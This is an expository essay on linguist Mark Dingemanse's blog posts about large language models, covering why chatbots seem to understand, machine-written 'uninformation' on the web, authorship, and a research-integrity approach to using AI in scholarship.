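# Mark Dingemanse's blog writings on large language models and AI hype

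## The blog and its account of why chatbots seem to understand

Mark Dingemanse is a professor of language and communication at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands, where he studies how people manage everyday conversation. He started his blog, *The Ideophone*, in 2007 as a new doctoral student. His supervisor worried that he was wasting his time and giving away his best ideas, but admitted the mistake a year later, after *Science* published one of the posts as a commentary. The blog is named after ideophones, the vivid sensory words he studied in his early research. Linguists first described them as a class in West African languages in the 1850s, as Dingemanse recounts in *Redrawing the margins of language* (2018). He led the project Elementary Particles of Conversation from 2018 to 2023 and now leads Futures of Language, which runs until 2029. He also works on an index of how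 open generative AI models are, which is relevant to open-washing, the practice of calling a model open while withholding what outsiders need to examine it.

Much of the blog has nothing to do with AI. Posts on chatbots sit among posts on reference software, predatory journals and colonial maps of Ghana. The main ones on AI are these, some with approximate dates:

- Around 2020: a post on "uninformation", his word for the endless plausible machine-made text he expected to fill the web
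- 2022: a post on the image generator DALL-E and the magazine *Cosmopolitan*
- Late 2022 or early 2023: a prediction, after ChatGPT's release, about how people would make money from uninformation
- 2023, before late August: "Malinowski (1922) on Large Language Models" and "Human creativity in the age of text generators"
- Around November 2023: a post on Descartes, Turing, animals and computers
- By spring 2025: a sarcastic review of a preprint on AI-generated word norms
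- Between spring 2025 and January 2026, in this order: "Why synthetic text is incompatible with science blogging", "Bringing about the singularity by giving up thinking", "Scientific publishing: AI in submissions", "On generative AI and reproducibility" and "Don't seek permission, center values"
- 2026: a passage from Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*, about a machine that would outgrow the earth in trying to reproduce one ordinary mind

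Dingemanse's explanation of why chatbots seem to understand is spread over several of these posts, a talk and a conference paper. He starts from the idea that language is something people do together, so strings of words are only part of it. He argues that chat design and well-formed replies lead users to credit the machine with more agency and intelligence than it has, while the users themselves do most of the interpreting. He presents the starting idea on the blog and states the rest most directly in the talk and the paper.

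### How a text generator produces an answer

Dingemanse often writes "text generator" for a large language model used to produce text, a term that avoids implying a mind. Such a model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

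When someone types a question, the chat software formats the conversation as a transcript, with markers showing whose turn it is. The model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the transcript and runs the model again, until an end-of-turn marker comes up. This process produces every word in the chatbot's reply, including "I".

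After this first training, a model may well continue a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model answers like a conversational partner because developers have trained it further on example instructions and on human ratings of competing answers, which makes the better-rated kind more probable. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2024), in *Large language models in everyday life*, name "helpfulness" and "authoritativeness" as the qualities of the better-rated answers. This matters to their case because a rater can easily reward an authoritative tone in a wrong answer.

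Their description fits the chatbots of 2024 better than the strongest systems of late 2026. Developers now also reward models for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests, and connect them to software tools for long stretches of work. Models still generate replies token by token, but training no longer rewards only text that resembles human writing or pleases human raters.

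### Language as something people do together

The title "Malinowski (1922) on Large Language Models" is a joke. Dingemanse presents Bronislaw Malinowski, the anthropologist who published *Argonauts of the Western Pacific*, his study of the Trobriand Islanders, in 1922, as a timely commentator on chatbots, while admitting that Malinowski did not write any of this on Substack. His serious claim is that language "is not actually about strings of words", and that language scientists should not confine themselves to models based on the assumption that it is.

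Malinowski's work supports this point. In a 1923 essay, he argued that an utterance gets its meaning from what he called the "context of situation", using the talk of men fishing from canoes as an example. An order shouted as the nets close is part of the fishing. A written copy of the words leaves out most of what gave them meaning.

Dingemanse's own research makes the idea more measurable. In a 2015 study of a dozen languages, he and his colleagues found that people in conversation stop to sort out a problem of hearing or understanding about once every minute and a half. One person says "huh?" or "who?" and the other repeats or rephrases. On this view, understanding is something two people keep checking together. Transcripts tend to omit the small words people use to check, and in another post Dingemanse complains of a "minor industry" in speech technology devoted to detecting and removing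 disfluencies. He reports that treating talk as sanitised text can harm voice interfaces. This finding is practical but narrow, because it concerns machines that people speak to and applies less to typed chat.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar position from cognitive science. They argue that inflated claims about language models rest on two unfounded assumptions: that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing whose essentials a model could capture, and that data can hold all of it. They see language as an activity that people take part in and a dataset does not.

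Even if all of this is right about people, it leaves open how much a machine can recover from written records of their talk. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that it can recover a great deal. They say that language gives its learners abstractions that generations of speakers have developed together, and that a powerful enough learning system, biological or artificial, that takes in language will learn a compressed model of the world. They can accept Malinowski's account of the fishermen and still expect the words to preserve enough information about the fishing. A definition of language cannot settle whether they are right.

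### Animals, computers and the chat window

In the post on Descartes and Turing, Dingemanse asks why people grant language to computers and deny it to animals. He suspects that a curious conception of language makes this asymmetry possible. The post draws on *Reimagining Language*, a 2023 essay he wrote with Rasenberg, Amha and colleagues. The essay compares people's dealings with animals to their dealings with smart speakers and language models.

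Both philosophers in the post treated language as a test of thought, though they reached different verdicts on machines. René Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to suit whatever someone said to it, as even the dullest person can, and that animals failed in the same way. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation should count as thinking. When words are the only evidence, a text generator scores very well, while a dog that waits its turn, follows a gaze and responds to what its owner just did scores nothing. Rasenberg and colleagues draw attention to what such a test leaves out, notably sequence and contingency, meaning the way each move in an interaction depends on the one before.

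The asymmetry Dingemanse describes is a tendency among those impressed by computers, since plenty of people deny language to computers too. Kesting (2025), in *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children*, also traces anthropomorphism about chatbots (crediting them with human qualities) to the Turing test, but adds an older notion that machines, like animals and formerly colonised people, merely imitate correct language. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, still takes Descartes's test as a starting point for asking whether language models use language creatively.

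In his talk *What makes LLMs so irresistible?*, Dingemanse moves from conceptions of language to product design. Instruction-tuned models come in a chat window and answer in well-formed sentences, and he argues that this conditions users to "over-attribute agency and intelligence". It also hides the fact that the user is doing the interpreting. The user has to decide what a vague reply means and notice when a reply is wrong. When people talk to each other, either one can say "huh?". A chatbot can produce a request for clarification, but the human still has to do most of the work of judging how far to trust the exchange.

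This is plausible, but it is the least tested part of the argument. Researchers could test it directly by showing one group of readers a set of answers as chat turns and another group the same answers as plain documents, then comparing how much understanding each group attributes to the source. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of the chat window from the effect of good answers.

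Another difficulty comes from the blog itself. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer have proposed that people treat social robots as interactive depictions, much as a theatre audience treats an actor as Hamlet. In a commentary, Dingemanse and a co-author agree that such robots don't need a new category of being and belong in a line of depictions that runs from Michelangelo's *David* to the talking Barbie doll. If this is also true of chatbots, someone who says "please" and "thank you" to one may be knowingly playing along, so their politeness is weak evidence of a mistaken belief about it.

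On another view, the word "over-attribute" assumes what is in dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas agrees with Dingemanse that much of intelligence is social and arises in dialogue, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that nobody has access to another being's inner state except through interaction, so if a machine does its part in a conversation, statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Dingemanse's best answer lies in the research on conversation, where doing one's part involves specific, observable work beyond giving a fluent reply.

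### Garfinkel's random counsellor

Dingemanse cites the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel for evidence that people can supply the meaning themselves. Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make sense of one another. In an experiment described in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he told ten undergraduates that they were trying out a new kind of counselling. Each student explained a personal problem over an intercom to a counsellor in another room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student disconnected the intercom and recorded a private comment on what the counsellor had said. The counsellor was fake, and gave yeses and noes in an order set in advance using a table of random numbers.

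The students took the answers as advice. They discussed what the counsellor had in mind and found reasons in a bare "no". When one answer contradicted another, they looked for an explanation. They thought the counsellor might have learned more about the case since, or that they might have put the question badly.

The design is clever because the replies were chosen at random before anyone asked a question. They therefore carried no information about the questions, and any fit between the two was the student's work. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld note that Garfinkel also gave people responses designed to conceal a lack of understanding, and statements that flatly contradicted what they could see. People went to great lengths to find a commonsense reading there too. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld therefore find it unsurprising that text tuned to please impresses its readers, and they write that the spread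 of language models may be "the greatest natural experiment in human sense-making" since Garfinkel's.

The comparison supports a limited but important conclusion, that people can feel understood without any understanding on the other side. A user's sense of rapport with a chatbot is therefore not proof of anything about the chatbot. But a chatbot's reply depends heavily on the question, so a question about a leaking tap gets an answer about taps. In Garfinkel's experiment, the answers did not depend on the questions at all, so it cannot show how much of the sense in a given chatbot exchange comes from the user and how much from the text.

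Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's own study examines records of people using language models, turn by turn, to see how users come to treat an interface as knowledgeable and how they rework their prompts to "coax text generators towards desired responses". Someone who rewrites a prompt four times and admires the fifth answer has contributed a good deal to that answer and may forget having done so. Close reading of transcripts is well suited to catching this, but it can't show how common it is.

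### Posts against hype

The 2022 post on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, is also about the hidden human share. Dingemanse describes DALL-E as producing "impressive visualizations of biased datasets". He points to OpenAI's own publicity animation, in which a koala dunking a basketball gives way to an array of old white men. His criticism is that a system that learns from existing pictures will reproduce who tends to appear in them.

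He then discusses *Cosmopolitan*, which in June 2022 ran what it billed as the first magazine cover by an artificial intelligence. According to the cover, the image took only 20 seconds to make. Dingemanse objects that this erases human labour, and he is right, since the digital artist Karen X. Cheng and the magazine's staff had worked through many prompts to produce the picture. His objection extends his point about interpretation to pictures, because the machine gets the credit for a result that people reached by choosing, discarding and trying again.

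"Bringing about the singularity by giving up thinking", from 2025, is closer to a one-liner. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the singularity as the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Dingemanse remarks that it may indeed be near, because having to deal with a flood of nonsense is making everyone more stupid. The logic is sound as far as it goes, since machines could overtake humans if human intelligence fell. But a joke can't establish the empirical claim that people are getting stupider, and by late 2026 machine intelligence was plainly rising as well.

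### The case for language as text

The sharpest opposition to the Malinowski post comes from *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025). Łukasz Borchmann, a researcher at the software company Snowflake, builds on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who defined language as everything that is said and written. On this definition, there is no hidden system behind the texts for a model to miss. Frequency of use organises language. Grammarians call common patterns rules and rare ones exceptions, and an error that becomes frequent enough turns into a new norm.

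Mańczak also held that synthesis validates analysis. Chemists know water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make it from those elements. He complained that linguists had never made a language out of their deep structures. Language models produce fluent text after training that pushes their predictions towards the frequencies in real text, and Borchmann counts this as a large-scale vindication. As for meaning, using a word like "justice" correctly takes mastery of its relations to "law", "fairness", "crime" and thousands of other words. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether that amounts to human-like understanding, since nobody asks a calculator what "1+2" truly means.

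Much of Borchmann's argument does not apply to Dingemanse, because its main targets are Ferdinand de Saussure's abstract system of signs and Noam Chomsky's innate grammar, and Dingemanse defends neither. In one post he objects to a preprint for treating Chomskyan linguistics as if it were the whole of linguistic theory, and points out that others have long worked on storage, retrieval and attention in ways directly relevant to computational models. Linguists as well as engineers make the case for these systems, including Futrell and Mahowald (2026) in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*.

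Dingemanse and Borchmann do disagree over the word "said". Mańczak's definition covers everything people say, including the "huh?", the overlapping talk and the half-second of hesitation before a refusal. Written text preserves little of that, so a follower of Mańczak who took the definition literally would have to concede that a model trained mainly on writing has seen a skewed sample of language. Borchmann could reply that such models are incomplete in practice but sound in principle, as he already describes them, and that recordings would fill the gap. Dingemanse would then need to show that even a perfect recording misses something. Malinowski thought it did, because a recording leaves out the objects around the speakers, such as their nets and canoe.

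Borchmann's argument is of little help on the question of users. Even if it does not matter whether a model understands, it may matter a good deal that people believe it does. Borchmann himself observes that users are amazed by human-like text and then disappointed when a model confidently presents something false, which is roughly what would happen if they attributed too much understanding to it.

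### What the proofs of 2026 change

Borchmann noted in 2025 that people accept the results of theorem-proving software without asking whether it grasps the foundations of set theory. The comparison with language models became nearly literal on November 23, 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted the releases that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

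The theorem concerns two ways to compute a single number from a square table of numbers, or matrix. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum, over every permutation σ of the columns, of the products a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n). The determinant is the same sum with a plus or minus sign on each term. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proofs establish that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Both have versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. In a November post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in his field, "for now".

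Garfinkel's students could make advice out of random yeses and noes, but nobody can make a Lean proof that way, because the checker rejects any proof with gaps, however authoritative the text sounds. The models' proofs therefore refute the view that their competence exists only in users' interpretations. Dingemanse makes the more modest claims that users attribute too much to the models and do most of the interpretive work, which doesn't imply that the models can do nothing. Even so, the proofs leave people with less of that work, since software did the checking. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they cared about and decide whether the result matters.

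Over-attribution is a gap between what people credit a system with and what it can do. The proofs show that models can now do more, so crediting one with real mathematical ability, which might have been an error in 2023, no longer is. But the proofs aren't evidence of what people credit models with. News of a famous theorem could well lead people to trust a chatbot more on matters where no checker exists, such as their health or their marriage, and the gap would then widen even as the models improved. This is a guess, but the proofs don't rule it out.

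They are also an odd test of the claim that language is more than strings of words, because formal proofs were deliberately built to work as strings. Unlike the talk in Malinowski's canoe example, a proof's validity doesn't depend on a speaker, a listener or a situation. Evidence on the claim would have to come from conversation, by looking at whether a system detects that it has misunderstood and what it does next. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Interactive probes*, propose evaluating dialogue systems in roughly this way, at the level of single actions, instead of using the usual scores for how human or fluent they seem.

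## Machine-written text on the web and the question of authorship

Unlike people using a chatbot, readers of a web page often don't know that a machine wrote the text, since whoever posted it need not say where it came from. Dingemanse began writing about such pages around 2020, some two years before ChatGPT. In later posts on creativity and science blogging, he considers whether a text generator's output has an author at all.

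### The uninformation loop

The early post describes a feedback loop. Once models have made text nearly free to produce, publishers use algorithms to tune it, presumably for search engines and social media feeds. The resulting pages then become raw material for more of the same, "uninformation feeding on uninformation". Dingemanse thought one didn't have to be cynical to find this virtually inevitable, because "the market forces are in place and they will be relentless".

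Those forces are older than the models. Around 2009, Demand Media was using software to work out which articles would attract searches and advertisers, and paying freelancers about $15 apiece to write them. An article that would earn $2 over its lifetime lost money at that price, but if a model can write it for a cent, the article makes a profit, and so do ten thousand others like it. Cheap text therefore makes the biggest difference on subjects that interest too few people for advertising to have covered a writer's fee.

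Old text can return as new text in two ways. A site owner can ask a model to rework whatever already ranks well, which may itself be machine-written. Askitas (2025) refers to this kind of recycling in *Notes on a World with Generative AI* when he describes synthetic content as both a product of cognitive work and its raw material. Developers can also train new models on web pages that older models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on its predecessors' output first loses rare content and eventually produces nonsense. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the decline stays limited if synthetic text is added to the human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what happens on the web. The models of late 2026 are also far stronger than those of 2020, even after years of machine text online, so any harm from this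 recycling falls mainly on readers.

### A prediction about money

After ChatGPT's release, Dingemanse made "a dystopian prediction" that text generation for the masses "enables a whole new form of monetization". The post's summary gives no further detail. The prediction is so broad that any income from machine-written text would fulfill it, though the requirement that the form of monetization be "whole new" is harder to meet.

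Much of what followed looks like Demand Media with lower costs. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* describes websites that quote a "Dr. Emily Bell" on matters the real Emily Bell never spoke about, and that give her Bell's job as director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. One of the sites, Indian Defense Review, used to belong to an academic journal on the Indian military and now publishes articles on signs of Atlantis and how to clean windows. It resembles many sites that the magazine's researchers traced to an Algerian search-optimisation agency. Another site credited an article containing made-up quotes to the television journalist Christiane Amanpour. A person could also invent quotes, so these cases don't prove that a model wrote every page, but they do show a business that needs plausible text and has little need for it to be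 true.

A spam campaign from 2025 is more likely to be something new. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury, who strongly suspected that a seller of market research, or a subcontractor, was using a language model to assess a small social media community, write a plausible application to join and then post links to the seller's reports. Older spam was easy to filter because it was the same for everyone. Kingsbury had to judge each application, knowing that wrongly rejecting one would cut a real person off from a niche community, and he didn't have the time or energy to do this. The evidence is one moderator's suspicion, but advertising figures would not measure the burden he describes.

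Publishers may also earn money from readers who want to avoid machine text. Morrison (2024), in *You'll get what you pay for*, forecast that free content would become increasingly synonymous with "AI slop" as more sites put up paywalls. Her main example, the news site Vox, only weakly supports a link with AI, because by her own account Vox began asking readers for money after advertising sales slumped in the pandemic. So people do make money from uninformation, as Dingemanse expected, but mostly in familiar ways, with the personalised spam coming closest to his "whole new form".

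### Creativity and authorship

"Human creativity in the age of text generators", one of the blog's most-read posts, is more favorable to the technology. Dingemanse grants that the fluency of language models may make them interesting tools for "rapidly exploring semantic and stylistic spaces". A writer can ask for the same paragraph as a legal notice, a sea shanty and a letter to an aunt, and compare within seconds how each version changes the meaning. But he objects that the "deceptive ease" of producing output also gives people countless new ways to appropriate ideas and erase authorship. A model trained on the work of many writers produces text without their names, and users can then put their own names on it.

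Doshi and Hauser (2023) tested part of this in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly assigned them to get no AI help, the option of one three-sentence starting idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing how the writers had worked.

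Raters scored the stories from the two AI groups 6.7% higher on novelty than the unaided stories and 6.4% higher on usefulness, meaning how appropriate, feasible and publishable a story seemed. Writers who could ask for five ideas gained the most, 8.1% on novelty and 9.0% on usefulness. Before writing, everyone had taken a quick test of inventiveness, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. People who did well on it gained almost nothing from the AI ideas. Those who did badly gained 10.7% on novelty and 11.5% on usefulness when offered five ideas, which brought them level with the others. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ between the groups.

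Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They scored each pair of lists a and b by their cosine similarity, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), multiplied by 100. Stories from writers offered one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in their group than unaided stories were to theirs. With five ideas, the difference was 0.72 points. These differences are small on a scale of 100, but the scores cluster closely, and even unaided stories averaged about 83 when compared with a random AI idea on the same topic.

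Each writer therefore benefits from the help, but readers of the whole collection get a little less variety. A later meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), which pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants, suggests the effect is general. People working with generative AI outperformed people without it by 0.27 standard deviations on creative tasks, but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations. This drop in diversity is much more worrying than the original result, although most of the pooled studies used models that are now old.

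Doshi and Hauser also asked raters about authorship. Once raters learned that a writer had been offered AI ideas, they assigned that writer less ownership of the story than an unaided writer, 25.4% less for one idea and 31.0% less for five. Most accepted AI as the source of an initial idea, but 70.2% rejected using it without acknowledgement. More agreed (51.7%) than disagreed (32.2%) that the people whose work the AI output was based on should be compensated. Ordinary readers thus roughly agree with Dingemanse about which uses are acceptable. The experiment can't show how often models appropriate ideas, because nobody traced GPT-4's suggestions back to the writers it had learned from.

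### "Animals that start with M"

In 2025 Dingemanse came across a blog that was publishing large numbers of posts with titles like "Animals that start with P" and "Animals that start with M". The blog was on Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs that listed 57,775 posts in October 2026, so its posts received DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals use for articles.

The posts' prose showed signs of machine writing. Dingemanse writes that an opening like the one to the M post "sets off my LLM alarm bells", and he lists an exultant tone, pompous words and gratuitous alliteration as symptoms. People can also write like that unaided. The titles are perhaps a stronger clue, since a series that works through the alphabet suits people typing homework questions into a search engine and has little to do with anyone's research. Style is a weak clue in general. When Doshi and Hauser asked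 raters to guess AI influence on a 100-point scale, they rated the AI-assisted stories only five or six points above the rest, and models have since become much better writers.

He concludes that synthetic text is "incompatible" with science blogging, however well it reads. His short blog post on where the reference software Zotero got its name suggests why. By his account, the post is apparently the only scientific documentation of the etymology, has long served as a source for Wikipedia, and has more than 15 scholarly citations. He found out the origin and published it under his own name, so others could rely on it and knew whom to ask. Before that post existed, a text generator would have had little to draw on but could still have produced a convincing etymology.

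The animal posts are easy to exclude because they contained nothing that readers couldn't find elsewhere. The case is harder when a researcher with a real finding and poor English has a model write it up. That post would add to knowledge, and a person would be accountable for it. Dingemanse can exclude it too only if he holds that composing the text is part of the scholarly work, which many scientists who see writing up as a chore would dispute.

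### Counting the flood

In October 2025 the search-marketing firm Graphite published *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, based on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graphite ran them through a commercial detector and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to a model. The share reached about half in late 2024 and then roughly levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, and the sample probably overstates the share because many news publishers block Common Crawl. Graphite also found that about 86% of the articles ranking in Google's results were human-written. Dingemanse was right about the quantity of machine-written text, but as of 2025 search engines were keeping much of it from readers.

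Kobak and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from the study of excess deaths in epidemics to estimate the use of language models in scientific papers. They looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release than earlier trends predicted. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024, though this processing could range from minor corrections to generating the whole text.

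On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In the announcement, "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI", arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October to 42,152, then a record, as *Times Higher Education* reported in November in "Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap". The cap only stops people who would have submitted three or more papers, and co-authors can take turns submitting. The continued rise suggests that a few prolific submitters account for only part of the growth.

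An increase in the number of papers doesn't necessarily mean a decline in quality. Some machine-written mathematics of 2026 is superb, including the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. arXiv reported that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", which is an informed observation rather than a measurement. Kusumegi and colleagues came closer to measuring quality in a 2025 *Science* study of about two million preprints. They found that researchers who started using language models then produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on field and background. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of later journal publication in papers written without AI, but with a worse chance in papers written with it. Publication is only a rough measure of quality, and people who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. Still, the result means that editors can no longer treat sophisticated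 prose as a sign of careful work.

The wish to publish more also predates AI. Before ChatGPT, Dingemanse was already complaining about the "cursed little histogram" of research output per year that thousands of universities display on their staff's profile pages. Text generators make it easier to fill that histogram.

### Whether misinformation needs the models

The machine learning researcher Bastian Rieck doubts that machine-written text matters much for what people believe. In *Misinformation Does Not Need Large Language Models*, he looked back in early 2024 on warnings that bad AI content would flood the internet. He had been rating Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts, and saw an immense amount of misinformation coming from "the same old sources", such as extremist media. He argued that these sources didn't need many articles because their readers were already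 inclined to believe them. If readers' demand is what limits misinformation, making it easier to produce changes little.

Rieck's evidence is one volunteer's impression of one platform, but his argument is good, and it counts against Loth (2026), who in *Industrialized Deception* sees language models as a means of producing deception on an industrial scale. It has less force against Dingemanse, because uninformation doesn't have to persuade anybody. The animal posts spread no conspiracy theory, and the harm they do is to take up the time of people who have to get past them. Models also make errors that nobody intended. *New sources of inaccuracy* contrasts these with human misinformation, which researchers attribute to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive. Rieck's argument depends on readers wanting to believe something, which someone checking a drug dose or looking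 for a reference does not.

### "Never a better time to be a scholar"

The uninformation post is gloomy, but it ends with the thought, which Dingemanse calls counterintuitive, that "there was never a better time to be a scholar". His reasoning is probably that when plausible text takes no effort to produce, people who can trace a claim to its source and vouch for it offer something scarce.

In October 2026, René Bekkers, who studies charitable giving, published a test on Rogue Scholar that gives this some support. He asked twelve AI search tools to find replications of experiments in his field. He and five colleagues had already found 48 by hand. The best tool found a third of them, and all twelve together found half. Up to 70% of one product's results were not replications, though the reports looked entirely plausible. Without the handmade list, nobody could have seen what the tools had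 missed. But the tools also found several replications that the team had missed because those papers used terms the team hadn't searched for.

Scarcity makes scholars more useful but doesn't make their work easier. The moderators who read 42,152 submissions a month are mostly scholars themselves, and the volume takes up time they could have spent on research.

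## Research integrity as the test for using AI in scholarship

Researchers also have to decide whether to use text generators in their own work. In *Don't seek permission, center values* (December 13, 2025), Dingemanse described a conversation he keeps having about this. When he talks about the harms of language models, someone asks about a use they have heard of, points out that everybody already uses the technology, or protests that surely nobody can ban it.

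In one session, a questioner suggested that a language model could at least do a first literature review. Others objected that models don't summarise reliably, that they return only the most average consensus view, and that nobody knows what they leave out. A reader new to a field can't spot an error stated confidently, and researchers who stop reading papers may lose the skill. The questioner gave up the example but felt sure that some other use was acceptable. Someone proposed programming. Participants then brought up deskilling, the security risks of "vibe-coding" (letting a model write code without examining it closely) and the problems sloppy code causes later. The questioner had meant a different kind of programming.

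Dingemanse calls this seeking permission, and writes that "we can play this game all day". He objects that it portrays critics as intolerant people who want to take away someone's toys, when nobody needed his permission. It also keeps the focus on a tech-first question, "how can I use this technology?" He would rather ask the values-first question of how to uphold the standards that make research robust and reproducible. In a footnote, he says he doesn't hide his distaste for Big Tech's models but rarely suggests banning them. When people accuse him of wanting a ban, he asks what made them think so.

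Dingemanse is a little hard on the questioner. Someone who moves from literature reviews to programming may be dodging the first objection, but may also have accepted it and want to know about a different case. He invites people to examine "any attested or conceivable use", which means going case by case. And a doctoral student whose university has rules on AI does need permission.

### The five values and a literature review

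The values come from the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity (2018). Dingemanse notes that the objections to the literature review appeal to them, but he leaves readers to match them up. It could go like this:

- Honesty means reporting one's process accurately and being open about uncertainty. Researchers who say they reviewed the literature, when they read only a model's digest of it, misreport their process.
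- Scrupulousness means being precise and thoughtful. Somebody has to check each summary against the paper, which uses up much of the time saved.
- Transparency means showing one's process so that others can build on it. A systematic reviewer lists databases, search terms and reasons for excluding papers, and another team can then repeat the search. A chatbot may offer a different selection tomorrow.
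- Independence means being impartial and unswayed by commercial or political interests. The company behind a model influences which sources it finds, for example by making deals with some publishers.
- Responsibility means considering the environment and accepting accountability for what one states. An author who cites a nonexistent paper can't pass the blame to the software.

The environmental part of the argument is weak for a single question, since Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini models uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy. It is stronger for training and for the combined use of a billion people.

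The list doesn't rule out using a model to suggest papers, provided the researcher reads them and searches in other ways too. The test is strict about a review that replaces reading. The list doesn't rank its values, so it doesn't settle cases where they conflict. For example, scrupulousness is a reason to use a model that finds relevant studies in a language the researcher can't search, even if nobody could repeat the search.

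### How well models summarise

In a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested how reliably language models summarise scientific texts by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals. They looked for summaries that claimed more than the source did, as when "the drug improved survival in this trial" becomes "the drug improves survival". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did this in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralised even when prompted for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones.

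These models are now old, and people are not very reliable either. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled studies of medical journals and found that authors misrepresented the source in about a quarter of the citations examined, and did so seriously in about 12%.

Invented sources are a separate problem. Joubert and Riedlinger warn in an editorial for the *Journal of Science Communication* that "ghost references", convincing citations of papers that don't exist, may get past peer review. Akari Asai and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its citations. Their system, OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers before it writes, and its citations were about as accurate as those of experts. When OpenScholar used GPT-4o to write its answers, expert judges preferred them to answers by other experts 70% of the time. Much of the unreliability therefore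 came from asking a model to cite from memory, a problem software can largely fix.

Omissions are harder to fix. Even combined, the search tools in René Bekkers's test missed half of the known replications. The participants' worry about what a model leaves out is therefore their best-supported objection, and omissions are also the errors readers are least able to notice.

Andres Algaba and colleagues asked language models to supply the missing references for recent machine learning papers, and the models favoured highly cited work even more than the human authors had. This supports the claim that models reproduce the average consensus when they work from memory. But a user can ask for dissenting views, and a model with a search tool can find them. Systems that proved VP ≠ VNP also did more than restate what a field already thinks.

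A 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin also provides some evidence on deskilling. Programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower on a later quiz about the library, though people who asked it for explanations did better than those who had it write their code. So it matters how people use the tool as well as which task they use it for.

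### The Radboud guidance

Dingemanse had already turned the values into practical rules in Radboud University's *Generative AI and research integrity*, which he wrote at the request of two research institutes in the Faculty of Arts. The document is labelled "version 1, April 2024", and he shared it on the blog in 2025. Its default is to avoid generative AI "unless you can do so honestly, scrupulously, transparently, independently and responsibly", which puts the burden of proof on the user.

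His main reason is that most current systems undermine these values by design. Companies train them on data of doubtful legality, exploit workers to tune them and change versions without explanation. The output erases authorship, which he considers a form of plagiarism, and tends towards the average take when research needs an original one. He adds that scholars who outsource their writing give up on thinking, because for them writing is thinking. He rejects the usual productivity argument because "we do not need more papers, faster".

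He still lists some limited uses. In writing, a model may help with synonyms, names for projects, or variations on a text that the researcher wrote and wants to learn from. In research, it may correct errors in scanned documents, generate artificial data for testing an analysis or protecting privacy, or add summaries and other descriptions to a dataset. For each use, he mentions an older alternative, such as a thesaurus, a colleague or an established method of analysis.

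He allows summaries in a dataset despite the objections to the literature review. The difference is that a researcher with ten thousand machine-written summaries can check a random two hundred, estimate the error rate and report it, whereas someone relying on a summary of a single paper has to read the paper to check it.

Anyone who goes ahead has to meet several conditions:

- Choose the most open models available, and run them locally
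- Keep a record of prompts, model versions and dates
- Keep personal, sensitive and work-related data out of services run by outside companies
- Disclose the use precisely, without describing the software as if it were a person
- Take full responsibility for errors, and never pass off the output as human work

He allows one possible exception to disclosure. Researchers who study generative AI may need to withhold from participants which texts a machine wrote, but they still have to disclose this to the ethics board and when they report the results.

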